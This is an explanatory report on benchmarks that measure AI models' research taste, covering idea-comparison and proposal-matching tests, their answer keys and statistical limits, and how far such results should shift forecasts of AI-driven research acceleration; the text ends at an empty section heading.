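# Research-taste evaluations of AI systems: what they measure and how far one result should move a forecast

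## What research taste is and why forecasts depend on it

Research taste is the judgement of which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from their results. In October 2026 P-Zero Research, a small group outside the large AI companies, reported that the taste of the leading AI models, or at least the part the group could test, had doubled every three months since the previous December. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also put the best model ahead of the human experts hired for comparison.

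The number matters because AI companies use their own models in their research. If the models come to do most of that research, each generation could speed up work on the next. The pace depends partly on the models' coding ability, which many tests measure, and partly on their judgement, which forecasters have mostly had to estimate from expert opinion.

### Taste and implementation

AI research divides roughly into research taste, which covers deciding what to do, and implementation, which covers writing, debugging and running the code for an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn, who use the term implementation in this sense, cite Yilin Huang for the division. Huang argued in a 2026 position paper that tests of AI research ability need to measure research judgement separately.

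Research taste consists of three skills that need not go together. The first is problem selection, such as deciding whether a team should spend its year on better training data or on a new model architecture. The second is designing experiments, and the third is interpreting the results, which includes noticing when a result is too small to mean anything. Jaffe and Sherburn call design and interpretation together "experimental taste", and they measure only that. A researcher could have a great deal of experimental taste and still spend a career on questions not worth asking.

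Suppose two researchers who code equally well each get 40 hours on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI models, and one training run takes an hour. Their task, based on a sample that Jaffe and Sherburn published, is to choose training text for a small language model from raw web pages in nine languages. The score is the model's average prediction error, with each language weighted equally. One researcher makes a sensible first selection of text, then spends most of the 40 runs adjusting the training settings around it and keeps the version that scores best.

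The other looks at the pool first. It holds 1.21 billion tokens of German (tokens are the word fragments that language models read) and only 12 million of Zulu, so giving every language an equal share of the training text would mean training on the same Zulu text between four and five times. She spends her first few runs finding out whether that repetition helps or hurts, since this is worth knowing early. She also trains once or twice on the same documents in a different order to see how much the score varies by chance, and from then on she ignores any gain smaller than that. Her code is no better than her colleague's, but after 20 hours she has the score that he will reach after 40.

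In practice, taste and implementation are harder to separate. Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a study done on behalf of the research organisation Epoch AI. One of them raised the case of an AI agent that tries a method from a published paper and produces code that does not run. Either the method does not work or the agent made a mistake, and anyone who cannot tell which will draw the wrong conclusion from the experiment, however good their judgement is otherwise.

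Owen's interviews are also an early source for the distinction between engineering and the rest of AI research. His participants described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Six of the eight stressed planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that these took little time compared with coding and debugging, which remained a core part of the job even for senior people. All eight expected engineering to drive any automation over the following five years. The full report, Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), adds that participants thought engineering was easier to automate than generating ideas, and named reasoning, novelty and reliability as the obstacles.

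The hours that each part of research takes don't measure its importance. One participant thought that an AI system able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their working time. If that 60% fell to zero and the rest stayed the same, the participant would work 2.5 times as fast (1 divided by 0.4), and further improvements in coding would add nothing. The parts of research that had seemed quick would then limit the pace. In 2024, most of the people Owen interviewed saw this as a remote prospect. By October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn could cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that agents were automating a large amount of the research inside such companies.

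Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. For forecasting, though, the coarse division is already very useful, because better coding and better judgement affect a company's need for computing power differently.

### Why better choices act like extra computing power

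Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. Faster coding lets its researchers launch experiments sooner, but each experiment still occupies the processors for just as long. Better taste reduces the number of experiments they need. If C is the computing power and T is the researchers' taste, measured so that an ordinary researcher has T = 1, the company gets the results that ordinary researchers would get from T × C. Doubling T therefore helps as much as doubling C. The second researcher in the example above has T = 2 relative to her colleague.

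Jaffe and Sherburn adopt this definition, but their multiplier applies only to time on a given machine. Twice the taste means reaching the same score in half the hours, not on half as many machines. Hours and machines are not interchangeable, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

The argument was prominent in AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), its supplement on the speed of that process, separates experiment implementation from experiment selection. Experiment selection includes ideas, priorities and the interpretation of results, so it covers more or less everything that "research taste" means in this report.

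They then imagine a "superhuman coder", an AI system as good as the company's best engineer, thirty times as fast, and cheap enough for the company to run thirty copies for every human researcher. Coding would speed up about a hundredfold, but they estimate that research as a whole would speed up only about fivefold, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to run next. The fivefold figure comes from multiplying guesses: a factor of 1.5 to 3 from concentrating computing power on the most urgent project, 1.2 to 2 from running smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 from wasting less, and so on. They estimate a 25-fold speed-up for a system that has the same advantages of speed and number and also matches the best human researchers in judgement. They expect "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" without better experiment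 selection.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median of eight answers was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 for better experiment selection. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that AI systems at the limits of intelligence could add a further factor of a thousand or more beyond the human range.

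This evidence is thin. Eight acquaintances were guessing about a hypothetical company, and the thousandfold figure rests mainly on the lack of any visible levelling-off among the best humans. In December 2025, a disclaimer was added to the forecast that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

The same document also describes an informal Twitter poll that asked people how much faster their research would go with ten times the computing power. The median of 185 answers was between 1.2 and 2 times. If taste works like computing power, these answers suggest that a tenfold gain in taste would at most double the pace of research. A forecaster who treats a multiplier on computing power as an equal multiplier on progress will therefore overestimate progress.

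But the people who answered that poll still had to write their code, and extra computing power does little to speed that up. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving a team five times its usual share of computing power would make it perhaps 1.5 times as fast today, and about five times as fast if it had superhuman coders. If they are right, a given gain in taste becomes more valuable as more coding is automated.

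They also expected taste to lag behind coding, because code is plentiful as training data and easy to check, while it is hard to check whether an experiment was worth running. They allowed a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would also be a fully superhuman researcher, since people are poor at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. Otherwise, their median estimate was that getting from one to the other would take four years of work by humans without AI help. A measurement showing that taste is improving quickly bears directly on that estimate, and therefore on how soon the larger speed-up would follow automated coding.

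### Terms for reading the results

A human baseline is the human result that a test compares a model's result to. It can be an average or a best performance. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best human attempt at each task as their expert baseline, which is harder to match than the average attempt by the same people.

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. It reflects chance differences in which tasks and runs were in the sample. It does not account for the possibility that the tasks differ from real research in some way that matters.

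A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double at a constant percentage growth rate. With a doubling time of d months, a quantity multiplies by 2^(12/d) in a year, so three months means a factor of 16. Small differences in d have large effects. Jaffe and Sherburn's 95% interval for their three-month figure runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, which corresponds to a range from more than hundredfold growth in a year down to about fivefold.

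How fast taste improves over calendar time depends partly on the general pace of the industry. To separate the two, a forecaster can plot taste against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model based on many benchmarks, and estimate how much taste improves with a given gain in general capability. Some takeoff models, which are mathematical models of how fast AI would progress once AI systems do the research, require this rate as an input.

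### From a score to a forecast

A score can fail to inform a forecast for several reasons. The first is that tests set different tasks. A model may have to rank ideas that other people wrote, propose its own, or work through a series of experiments on a fixed question. A person can be good at judging ideas but bad at coming up with them, and there is no obvious reason to expect models to be more even.

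A test of research taste also needs a standard for what counts as a good answer. This can be expert opinion or a realised outcome, meaning what happened when somebody tried the idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores models by whether they share experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals. The paper estimates that these researchers agree with one another 77% of the time. Realised outcomes don't depend on experts agreeing, but they are available only where someone can run the experiment and measure the result at reasonable cost, so tests that use them favour questions with quick answers.

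A claim that an AI system has surpassed human experts also depends on which experts it was compared with and the conditions they worked under. Beating a capable researcher who first saw the problem a few days ago is a smaller achievement than beating a company's strongest team on a problem that team has studied for years.

It is probably hardest to establish whether the result transfers to research at the leading AI companies. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its makers distinguished taste in research whose results are easy to verify from taste in research whose results are hard to verify, and thought it was unclear how well gains on one hard-to-verify benchmark carry over to others. A test can also overstate how good models are at real research and still give the right doubling time, as it would if they were always half as good in real research as on the test. But if real research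 drew on some other skill that improves more slowly, the doubling time would be wrong too.

How far a result should move a forecast also depends on what the forecaster already believed. Someone who had assumed that taste would double about as fast as the test found has little to revise, however sound the test. A forecaster who expected taste to trail coding by years has more to revise, in proportion to their confidence in the test and in its transfer to real research. Until now, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, the figures for taste in such forecasts have come from expert judgement. Many forecasters' earlier beliefs were therefore loosely held guesses, which a single measurement can reasonably move further than it would move a belief backed by years of data.

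## Tests that ask a model to judge research ideas

One way to test research taste is to show a model two research ideas and ask which is better. The model doesn't have to propose or carry out anything, so a test can cover hundreds of ideas with few resources.

Each test needs an answer key to mark the model's choices. Some tests use realised outcomes, and Baig and colleagues use expert preferences in TASTE. Others use the scientific community's response to the finished work, such as its citations or the journal that accepted it. An idea can work well but attract few citations, and experts can prefer an idea that later fails, so a model that does well on one key may do badly on another.

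### How much a guesser scores

Random guessing picks the better of two ideas 50% of the time. Several of these tests use stricter scoring because language models often favour an idea for its position in the question. They show the model each pair twice, once in each order, and give it the point only if it picks the better idea both times. A model that always picks the first idea then scores zero, and one that guesses randomly each time scores 25%. A model that consistently follows an irrelevant rule, such as preferring the longer title, scores about 50%.

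Under this rule, the gains from training can look larger than they are. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model scored 5.3% before it was trained to judge papers and 61.9% afterwards. A model can go from 5% to 50% just by becoming consistent, so most of that gain could have come from learning to ignore the order of each pair. A score of 50% can also hide some real ability, if the model contradicted itself on many pairs and was usually right on the rest.

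### Experimental results as the answer key

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) built its test from the results tables of AI conference papers. A language model extracted the methods that each paper compared and summarised them without their results. The test pairs methods from the same paper, since different papers may use different data or settings. The winner is the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.

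Sixteen students checked the pairs against the original papers. They most often corrected cases where the language model had treated higher scores as better on a measure where lower scores were better. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of labels that reviewers found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

The test set has 1,585 pairs in both the June 2025 paper and its NeurIPS 2025 abstract. Wen and colleagues gave a later group 1,750 pairs, so more than one version is in use, and scores from different versions are only roughly comparable.

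At least one idea in each test pair appeared after 1 June 2024, which Wen and colleagues give as GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises papers from before that date. This system got 77% of the test pairs right. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with the same tool, and OpenAI's o3 scored about the same. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which may understate the models' performance under the two-order rule. For example, if GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers on 80% of the pairs, it would have been right on 65% of those.

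To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs on five topics in language-model research and recruited five researchers for each topic. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction. The groups' majority votes were right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). If the two scores were independent samples, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 10 points, so the 15.5-point gap is suggestive at best. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the human score to 60%, two pairs behind the system.

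The experts had almost no shared view of which ideas would work. Individual researchers matched the majority of their own group 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement among conference reviewers. But each person's vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 ideas that had never appeared online, about half from a language model and half from human experts. For an earlier study, researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the baseline method it was meant to beat and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and if baselines usually win, always picking the baseline would also beat 50%.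 The model cannot have seen the answers to these pairs, but 33 pairs are too few to establish much.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used a larger source, the public leaderboards on Papers with Code, which ranked methods by their benchmark scores. They made 11,488 pairs of methods and set aside 869 for testing. The winner in each pair is the method with the better score on the leaderboard. A small fine-tuned model (8 billion parameters) scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, an abstract from the ICLR 2026 conference, has the same dataset size and scores, so a forecaster should not count it as a second study.

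The small model's lead depended on the test pairs resembling its training pairs. Both sets came from the same leaderboards and years, so it could learn what kinds of method tend to win on each leaderboard. When Mule and colleagues tested it on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. A variant they had trained to reason before answering scored 49.1%, but its explanations often became superficial, and it sometimes justified a choice by calling an idea more recent when neither description had a date. The same variant scored 67.5% on the 1,750 pairs from Wen and colleagues, so some of what it had learned carried over.

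A high score on this kind of key means a model can often tell which method will do better on a given measure. This is mostly experimental taste, since someone else has already chosen the goal. Such a model could also save computing power. Suppose each pair contains one idea worth running and one that isn't. Picking at random finds the good idea half the time, so a team that follows a 77% accurate model needs about two-thirds as much computing power to get the same number of good results. TasteVal also includes an experiment on predicting scores.

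The published record is a biased sample of ideas. Researchers tend to publish methods that won and to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so a model could score well by spotting which method was the researchers' own. Wen and colleagues checked for such shortcuts and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. For 34, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong idea. The system somewhat favoured complex and specialised ideas, for instance, and Wen and colleagues say they cannot rule out other spurious cues.

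An answer key based on which method won leaves out part of good judgement, even if it is perfectly accurate. A researcher may sensibly run an experiment that will probably fail, because a success would change the whole project or a failure would rule out an expensive plan. Under this kind of key, that choice would be scored as a mistake.

### Citations and journal rank as the answer key

Citations are available for almost every field, and collecting them doesn't require recruiting experts. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. This is the slope of a straight line fitted to the paper's running total of citations over fixed time windows. A paper whose total goes from 10 to 30 to 50 over three windows has a slope of 20 citations per window. One that goes from 50 to 55 to 60 has a slope of only 5, although it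 has more citations in total.

The study uses 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from the first three months of 2024. It treats citation velocity as a decent measure of how much a piece of research unblocked the field, but acknowledges a tilt towards algorithm and efficiency improvements that others can use quickly. Because every paper had at least 20 citations, the test separates moderately successful papers from very successful ones and leaves out most of the ideas that a researcher with good taste would avoid.

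Tong and colleagues worked on a far larger scale, building 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. They matched the papers in each pair by field and date, and counted the one with clearly more citations as better. The model has to pick the better paper from titles, abstracts and publication dates alone. They trained a family of models called Scientific Judge by rewarding each correct choice, and the best of these scored 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the two are effectively tied. On the computer science pairs, the closest to AI research, GPT-5.4 led by 87.5% to 83.5%.

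A model may simply remember which older papers became famous. Tong and colleagues therefore tested Scientific Judge on papers from 2025, after the period its training pairs covered. It scored 83.1%, compared with 71.7% for the same model before training. The improvement persisted on papers released after the underlying model, so memory can't be the whole explanation. To avoid this problem, *Proof of Time*, a related benchmarking framework, gives models a frozen collection of evidence from before a cut-off date and asks them to forecast later citations, awards and benchmark records.

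Citations still depend on many things besides quality. Suppose that 1,000 research groups work on one topic and 50 on another. If a tenth of the groups cite a good paper on their topic, it gets 100 citations in the popular area and 5 in the other. A mediocre paper in the popular area, cited by one group in fifty, gets 20. A model that ranked papers only by how popular their topics were would put the mediocre paper above the good one from the smaller field. Famous authors have a similar advantage because more people see their work. Once a paper becomes the standard reference, others also cite it out of habit.

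Tong and colleagues tried to remove some of these influences. In one set of 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter of the year. In another set of 245 pairs, the papers had closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets, so it is unlikely that Scientific Judge had only learned to recognise prestigious groups or broad fashions. Tong and colleagues accept that such controls cannot remove every bias, that their field categories are coarse, and that some important papers gather few citations at first.

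In one of their examples, the model had to choose between two July 2025 papers, one on a reinforcement learning algorithm and the other on generating training instructions. It correctly chose the algorithm, reasoning that algorithms stay useful longer than methods of preparing data, which change quickly. That is a sensible way to forecast how much other people will use a paper, but it still doesn't settle which group did better research. Inside a company, most results never become papers, and the most valuable experiment of the year may be one that stopped a bad project.

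Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, use journal rank instead of citations, because citations depend on the prestige of journals and authors and take years to build up, so a reviewer who has to decide now doesn't have them. In their main study, they took 120 management articles from 19 journals, which the management specialists among them had sorted into four tiers. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing. The model had to say which tier of journal had published the article, so random guessing would score about 25%.

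Eleven leading models averaged 31.1% on Gong and colleagues' test of judging research pitches. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members also judged pitches, and their majority vote was right on 41.6% of those where the vote was not tied. The best fine-tuned model, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 59.2% after training on 4,479 other pitches. Fine-tuned models also did well in seven other social sciences, with the best scores ranging from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

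Editors were surprisingly poor at predicting editorial decisions, partly because the pitches leave out methods and results, which editors rely on heavily when they accept a paper. Each pitch also had only about three expert ratings, so the majority vote pooled few opinions. Agreement within the human panels was barely above chance, at 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

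Thousands of past decisions can still contain a pattern that no single editor could describe, and the fine-tuned models evidently learned one. It is less clear whether that pattern reflects the quality of the ideas. Editors at top journals may prefer certain theories and topics out of tradition, and a model that learned those preferences would score well. Gong and colleagues treat journal tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work and do not claim that it measures true quality.

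### Expert preference as the answer key

Much of AI safety research has no agreed measure of success, so Baig and colleagues relied on expert opinion for TASTE. They started from 93 research proposals by people at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals. This produced 45 questions with three proposals each. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them assessed each question, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

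The first scores were close to useless as an answer key. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. But among judgements that researchers had marked as strongly confident, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. Discussion seems to have made researchers' strong confidence a better guide to which judgements other people would share.

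Recordings of the discussions suggest why. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. A short conversation can fix both problems. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty, which are harder to resolve by talking. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so the conversation itself seems to have helped. However, the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons and has a standard error of about 6 points.

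Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and they allowed no proposal to appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate 77% agreement. The estimate ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they drop to meet the ten-appearance limit. Their August 2026 summary gives 83% for the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and one of those two supplied 38, so a model that shared the taste of the other eight could do poorly.

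Disagreement among the experts also limits how high a model can score. Suppose each researcher recognises the truly better proposal with probability p and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For agreement of 77%, p is about 0.87, so a judge who was always right would match about 87% of the labels. This agreement ceiling would be somewhat higher if the researchers who supplied the labels were more reliable than those who checked them. With the original 53% agreement, the ceiling would have been about 62%, too close to guessing for the test to be very useful. Baig and colleagues give 77% as human performance, but this figure measures how well one researcher predicts another, and a model could beat it and still have room to improve.

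None of the 19 models tested came close. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 60% at its maximum reasoning effort. A score of 60% on 92 pairs has a standard error of the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 92, or about 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Testing 19 models also makes a high top score more likely by chance. If 19 people tossed a coin for every pair, the best of them would also score about 60% on average.

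Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result was not just luck. It scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort, and it improved by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. But the 12-point gain amounts to only 11 pairs, and because the pairs overlap, the true error is larger than 5 points. Four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs, so a model that misjudges one of them can get ten answers wrong.

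The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported, at about two and a half times its standard error. But when Baig and colleagues removed the four frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers 70%, a difference that chance could easily produce on the remaining 52 pairs. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores, which the models could not do.

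Some of the models' errors seem to come from misunderstanding the task. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answer the same question. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to reward a proposal for answering the question more directly, but the models often did. Fable 5 got 31% of these pairs right when it could see the question and 47% when it could not. On pairs from different questions, it scored 69% with the questions visible. The wording of the request also mattered, as Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own.

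### Why experts lose on one key and win on another

The table compares the main results. A model that guesses scores 25% on the test by Gong and colleagues, 50% on TASTE, and between 0% and 50% on the other three tests, depending on how consistently it answers.

| Test | The better idea is the one that | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | won on more benchmarks | 51.9% (GPT-4.1) | 77.0%; 64.4% on the experts' 45 pairs | 48.9% on 45 pairs |
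| Mule and colleagues | scored higher on a leaderboard | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% | not tested |
| Tong and colleagues | gained more citations | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | not tested |
| Gong and colleagues | belongs to a higher journal tier (four tiers) | 31.1% (mean of 11 models) | 59.2% | 41.6% |
| Baig and colleagues | a safety researcher preferred | 60% (Fable 5) | not tested | 77% |

The models that beat experts had all been fine-tuned on thousands of examples labeled by the same criterion as the test, while the experts had seen none. People who assess research for a living rarely find out whether the ideas they turned down would have worked, and the researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues had no practice with this kind of question. The comparison would be fairer if the experts could first study a few hundred pairs with the answers. The editors in the management study outperformed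 models without fine-tuning, and the researchers in the Wen study did about as badly as such models. These results are easier to reconcile with TASTE than the headlines suggest.

The human score also means something different on TASTE because the experts wrote the answer key, which gives them an advantage that doesn't depend on being right about research. If all ten researchers held the same mistaken theory about which safety methods will work, they would agree with one another and score very well. The same people could score below 50% on a test that scored answers against experimental results.

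The models' weakness on TASTE may be easy to correct through training, because they could apparently recognise what the researchers valued but gave it little weight. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance, which were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel, but novelty had almost no effect on the models' own choices.

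Fine-tuning on a few thousand such judgements might therefore close much of the gap. The trained model would have learned how much weight a handful of safety researchers give to novelty. It would be useful for sorting proposals for them, but this would not show that the proposals it favoured led to better research. A low score doesn't show that a model has poor taste either, since nobody has run the projects and the model's emphasis on importance could turn out to be the better policy.

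Tests based on experimental results avoid that problem, but a fine-tuned model's success on them may not extend to new kinds of research. The model that Mule and colleagues trained lost its whole lead over GPT-5 when the pairs came from other fields. Researchers at a leading AI company often work on methods that have no leaderboard or stock of earlier comparisons to train on. They also choose among many ideas with different costs, and they can try an idea on a small scale before committing to it. Of these tests, the one with 33 unpublished ideas comes closest to those conditions, since experts had tried each idea and the model could not have read the result, but someone else had still narrowed each choice to two.

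## Tests that ask a model to propose the research

Researchers usually have to come up with ideas before they can choose among them, and even perfect judgement is no use to a model that never writes a good one. Suppose one in ten of a model's ideas is worth pursuing. If the model can't tell which, a team that follows its suggestions will waste nine experiments out of ten. If it recognises good ideas perfectly, it can write twenty and have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one good idea among them.

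Proposals are also harder to score than choices between two ideas, because they have no single right answer. A field has many good next projects, most of which nobody has written down. Experts can rate proposals, but their ratings can mislead. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, describes two studies by Si and colleagues. Experts in the first rated language models' ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, but the models' advantage disappeared in the second, when researchers carried the ideas out. Four tests from 2026 therefore compare proposals with the papers that researchers later published, the result of running the proposed experiment, or the step that a person took in the same situation.

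### Matching proposals against later papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals for new work, and compared the proposals with papers that appeared between January and August 2026. The test covers machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. In the main experiment, each model wrote 300 proposals per area under each of four conditions. In one, the agents knew only the definition of the area. In the others, they also had an assigned topic, a map of existing work in the area, or a topic and access to other agents' proposals.

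The citation score measures how much the reference lists of the proposals and the human papers overlap. For two documents, the overlap is the number of papers that both cite divided by the number that at least one cites, so two documents that each cite 20 papers and share 5 have an overlap of 5/35, or 14%. Zhong and colleagues match each proposal with the closest human paper and each human paper with the closest proposal, then average the overlaps for each set of matches. They combine the two averages so that the score is high only if both averages are high.

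For the idea score, a language model summarises every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model compares each human paper with the five most similar proposals and decides whether any of them matches it on each heading. A heading counts for more if human papers rarely match each other on it. Its weight is −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of human papers that match another human paper on that heading. A heading that matches half the time has a weight of 1, and one that matches one time in 32 has a weight of 5.

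On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. Zhong and colleagues set the human level by scoring the 2026 papers against one another. For ideas, that level is only 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area, so the agents anticipated roughly 2% of the weighted content of the human papers.

The comparison favours the humans in two ways. First, each area had between 1,136 and 5,188 human papers, compared with 300 proposals. This turned out not to matter much, since the scores of two models levelled off well below the human level even when they wrote as many proposals as there were papers. Second, the humans could draw on newer work, an advantage that is harder to remove. Somebody who published in August 2026 could build on work from that January, while the agents' literature stopped the previous December. Four of the six models may have seen some of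 the 2026 papers in training, but they matched fewer human ideas than the two older models did, at 14% of the human level against 26%.

The agents' proposals were closer to the human papers on problems than on methods. One of the papers concerns mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts (the experts) for each token and lose time fetching experts that are not in memory. The paper's solution was to train the component that chooses experts so that it favours recently used ones. One agent proposed leaving the model unchanged, predicting which experts it would need and fetching them early. Under the scoring rule, this proposal matches the paper on the problem but not on the method, although it is a reasonable thing to try.

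IdeaForecastBench, a similar test, gives much higher numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided machine learning papers from 2024 and 2025 into 52 overlapping topics. At each of 12 monthly cut-off dates, a model receives a topic's earlier papers and proposes five ideas. Software then finds the ten papers from roughly the next four months that most resemble each idea. A judge model gives each paper three scores from 0 to 3, for agreement on the problem, agreement on the method, and how specifically it carries out the idea. An idea counts as a match if the first two scores total at least 5 and the third is at least 2.

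Given a one-paragraph summary of the earlier papers, the small model Qwen2.5-14B had at least one match among its five ideas 95% of the time, and 55% of all its ideas matched. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 76% and 30%. Qwen may have scored higher partly because its ideas were vaguer. A proposal to make language models cheaper by skipping unnecessary computation will match some paper in almost any period. Li and colleagues had a model rate the breadth of 832 ideas, without seeing the later papers, on a scale from 0 (narrowest) to 12 (broadest). GPT-4.1's ideas averaged 3.6 and Qwen2.5-14B's averaged 6.5. Across the whole sample, 21% of the narrowest ideas matched, compared with 41% of the broadest. Qwen still led under a stricter matching rule, but broad ideas can pass a strict rule too, and Li and colleagues do not claim to know how much of the gap comes from breadth.

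The scores also depend on the judge. When Li and colleagues used a second judge, GPT-4.1's score rose from 76% to 82%, while the score of a forecasting system they had trained fell from 55% to 30%. Some of that fall came from technical failures, because the second judge gave no usable verdict on the trained system's ideas in 72 of the 624 cases. Human judges are not a firm standard either. In an earlier study for the same project, agreement among eight annotators on what counted as a match was 0.135 out of 1, not far above chance.

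The 95% match rate in one test is compatible with agents reaching only 18% of the human level in the other, because the two tests count in opposite directions. Li and colleagues start from the model's ideas and look for any paper that resembles each one, whereas Zhong and colleagues start from the human papers and look for proposals that cover them. A model that proposed five variations on the most fashionable topic could do well in the first test and cover almost none of the human papers in the second.

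### Does matching only measure conformity?

Both tests score a proposal by what other researchers chose to do, so a correct and original idea scores zero if nobody pursued it, while a mediocre one scores well if ten groups had it. This matters a great deal for forecasts of AI progress, which depend on how much a model's ideas would speed up research. If other people will publish an idea within eight months anyway, a company that thinks of it now gains at most those eight months. The ideas that would speed up its research most are those it would otherwise have waited years for, and these are the least likely to match other researchers' work.

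Zhong and colleagues accept that a match score does not establish whether research is good or bad, but they conclude from a blind review that the agents' low scores reflect a deficit in taste. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Half of the proposals matched a human paper, and half of the papers matched a proposal. If the unmatched proposals were good ideas that the field had overlooked, reviewers should have liked them about as much as the matched ones. On scales from 0 to 100, reviewers gave the unmatched proposals 47 for expected success and 38 overall, and the matched ones 54 and 39.

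A difference of 7 points is only about a third of a step on the reviewers' five-step scale, and each group had 48 proposals. The reviewers also belong to the research community whose choices form the answer key, so if the field wrongly dismisses an approach, they will probably expect it to fail too. Their comparison of proposals with human papers, which put the proposals 20 points behind on expected success, is even harder to interpret. They read abstracts, and researchers who have finished a project usually say in the abstract that it worked. The blinding was also weak, since the reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the papers.

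The same review gives a reason to distrust match scores as a measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 23 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest but received the highest, 47, close to the human papers' 49. The review covered only 16 proposals per model, but the gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhong and colleagues told the judge to ignore differences in the level of detail, which may partly explain the result. A vague proposal can then match a much more precise paper, which would fit what Li and colleagues found about breadth.

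So the objection is largely right. The match scores show that models mostly don't think of the same things as human researchers, though none of the six models was a flagship of a leading AI company. The scores provide little evidence about whether the models' own ideas were worse.

### Running the proposed experiments

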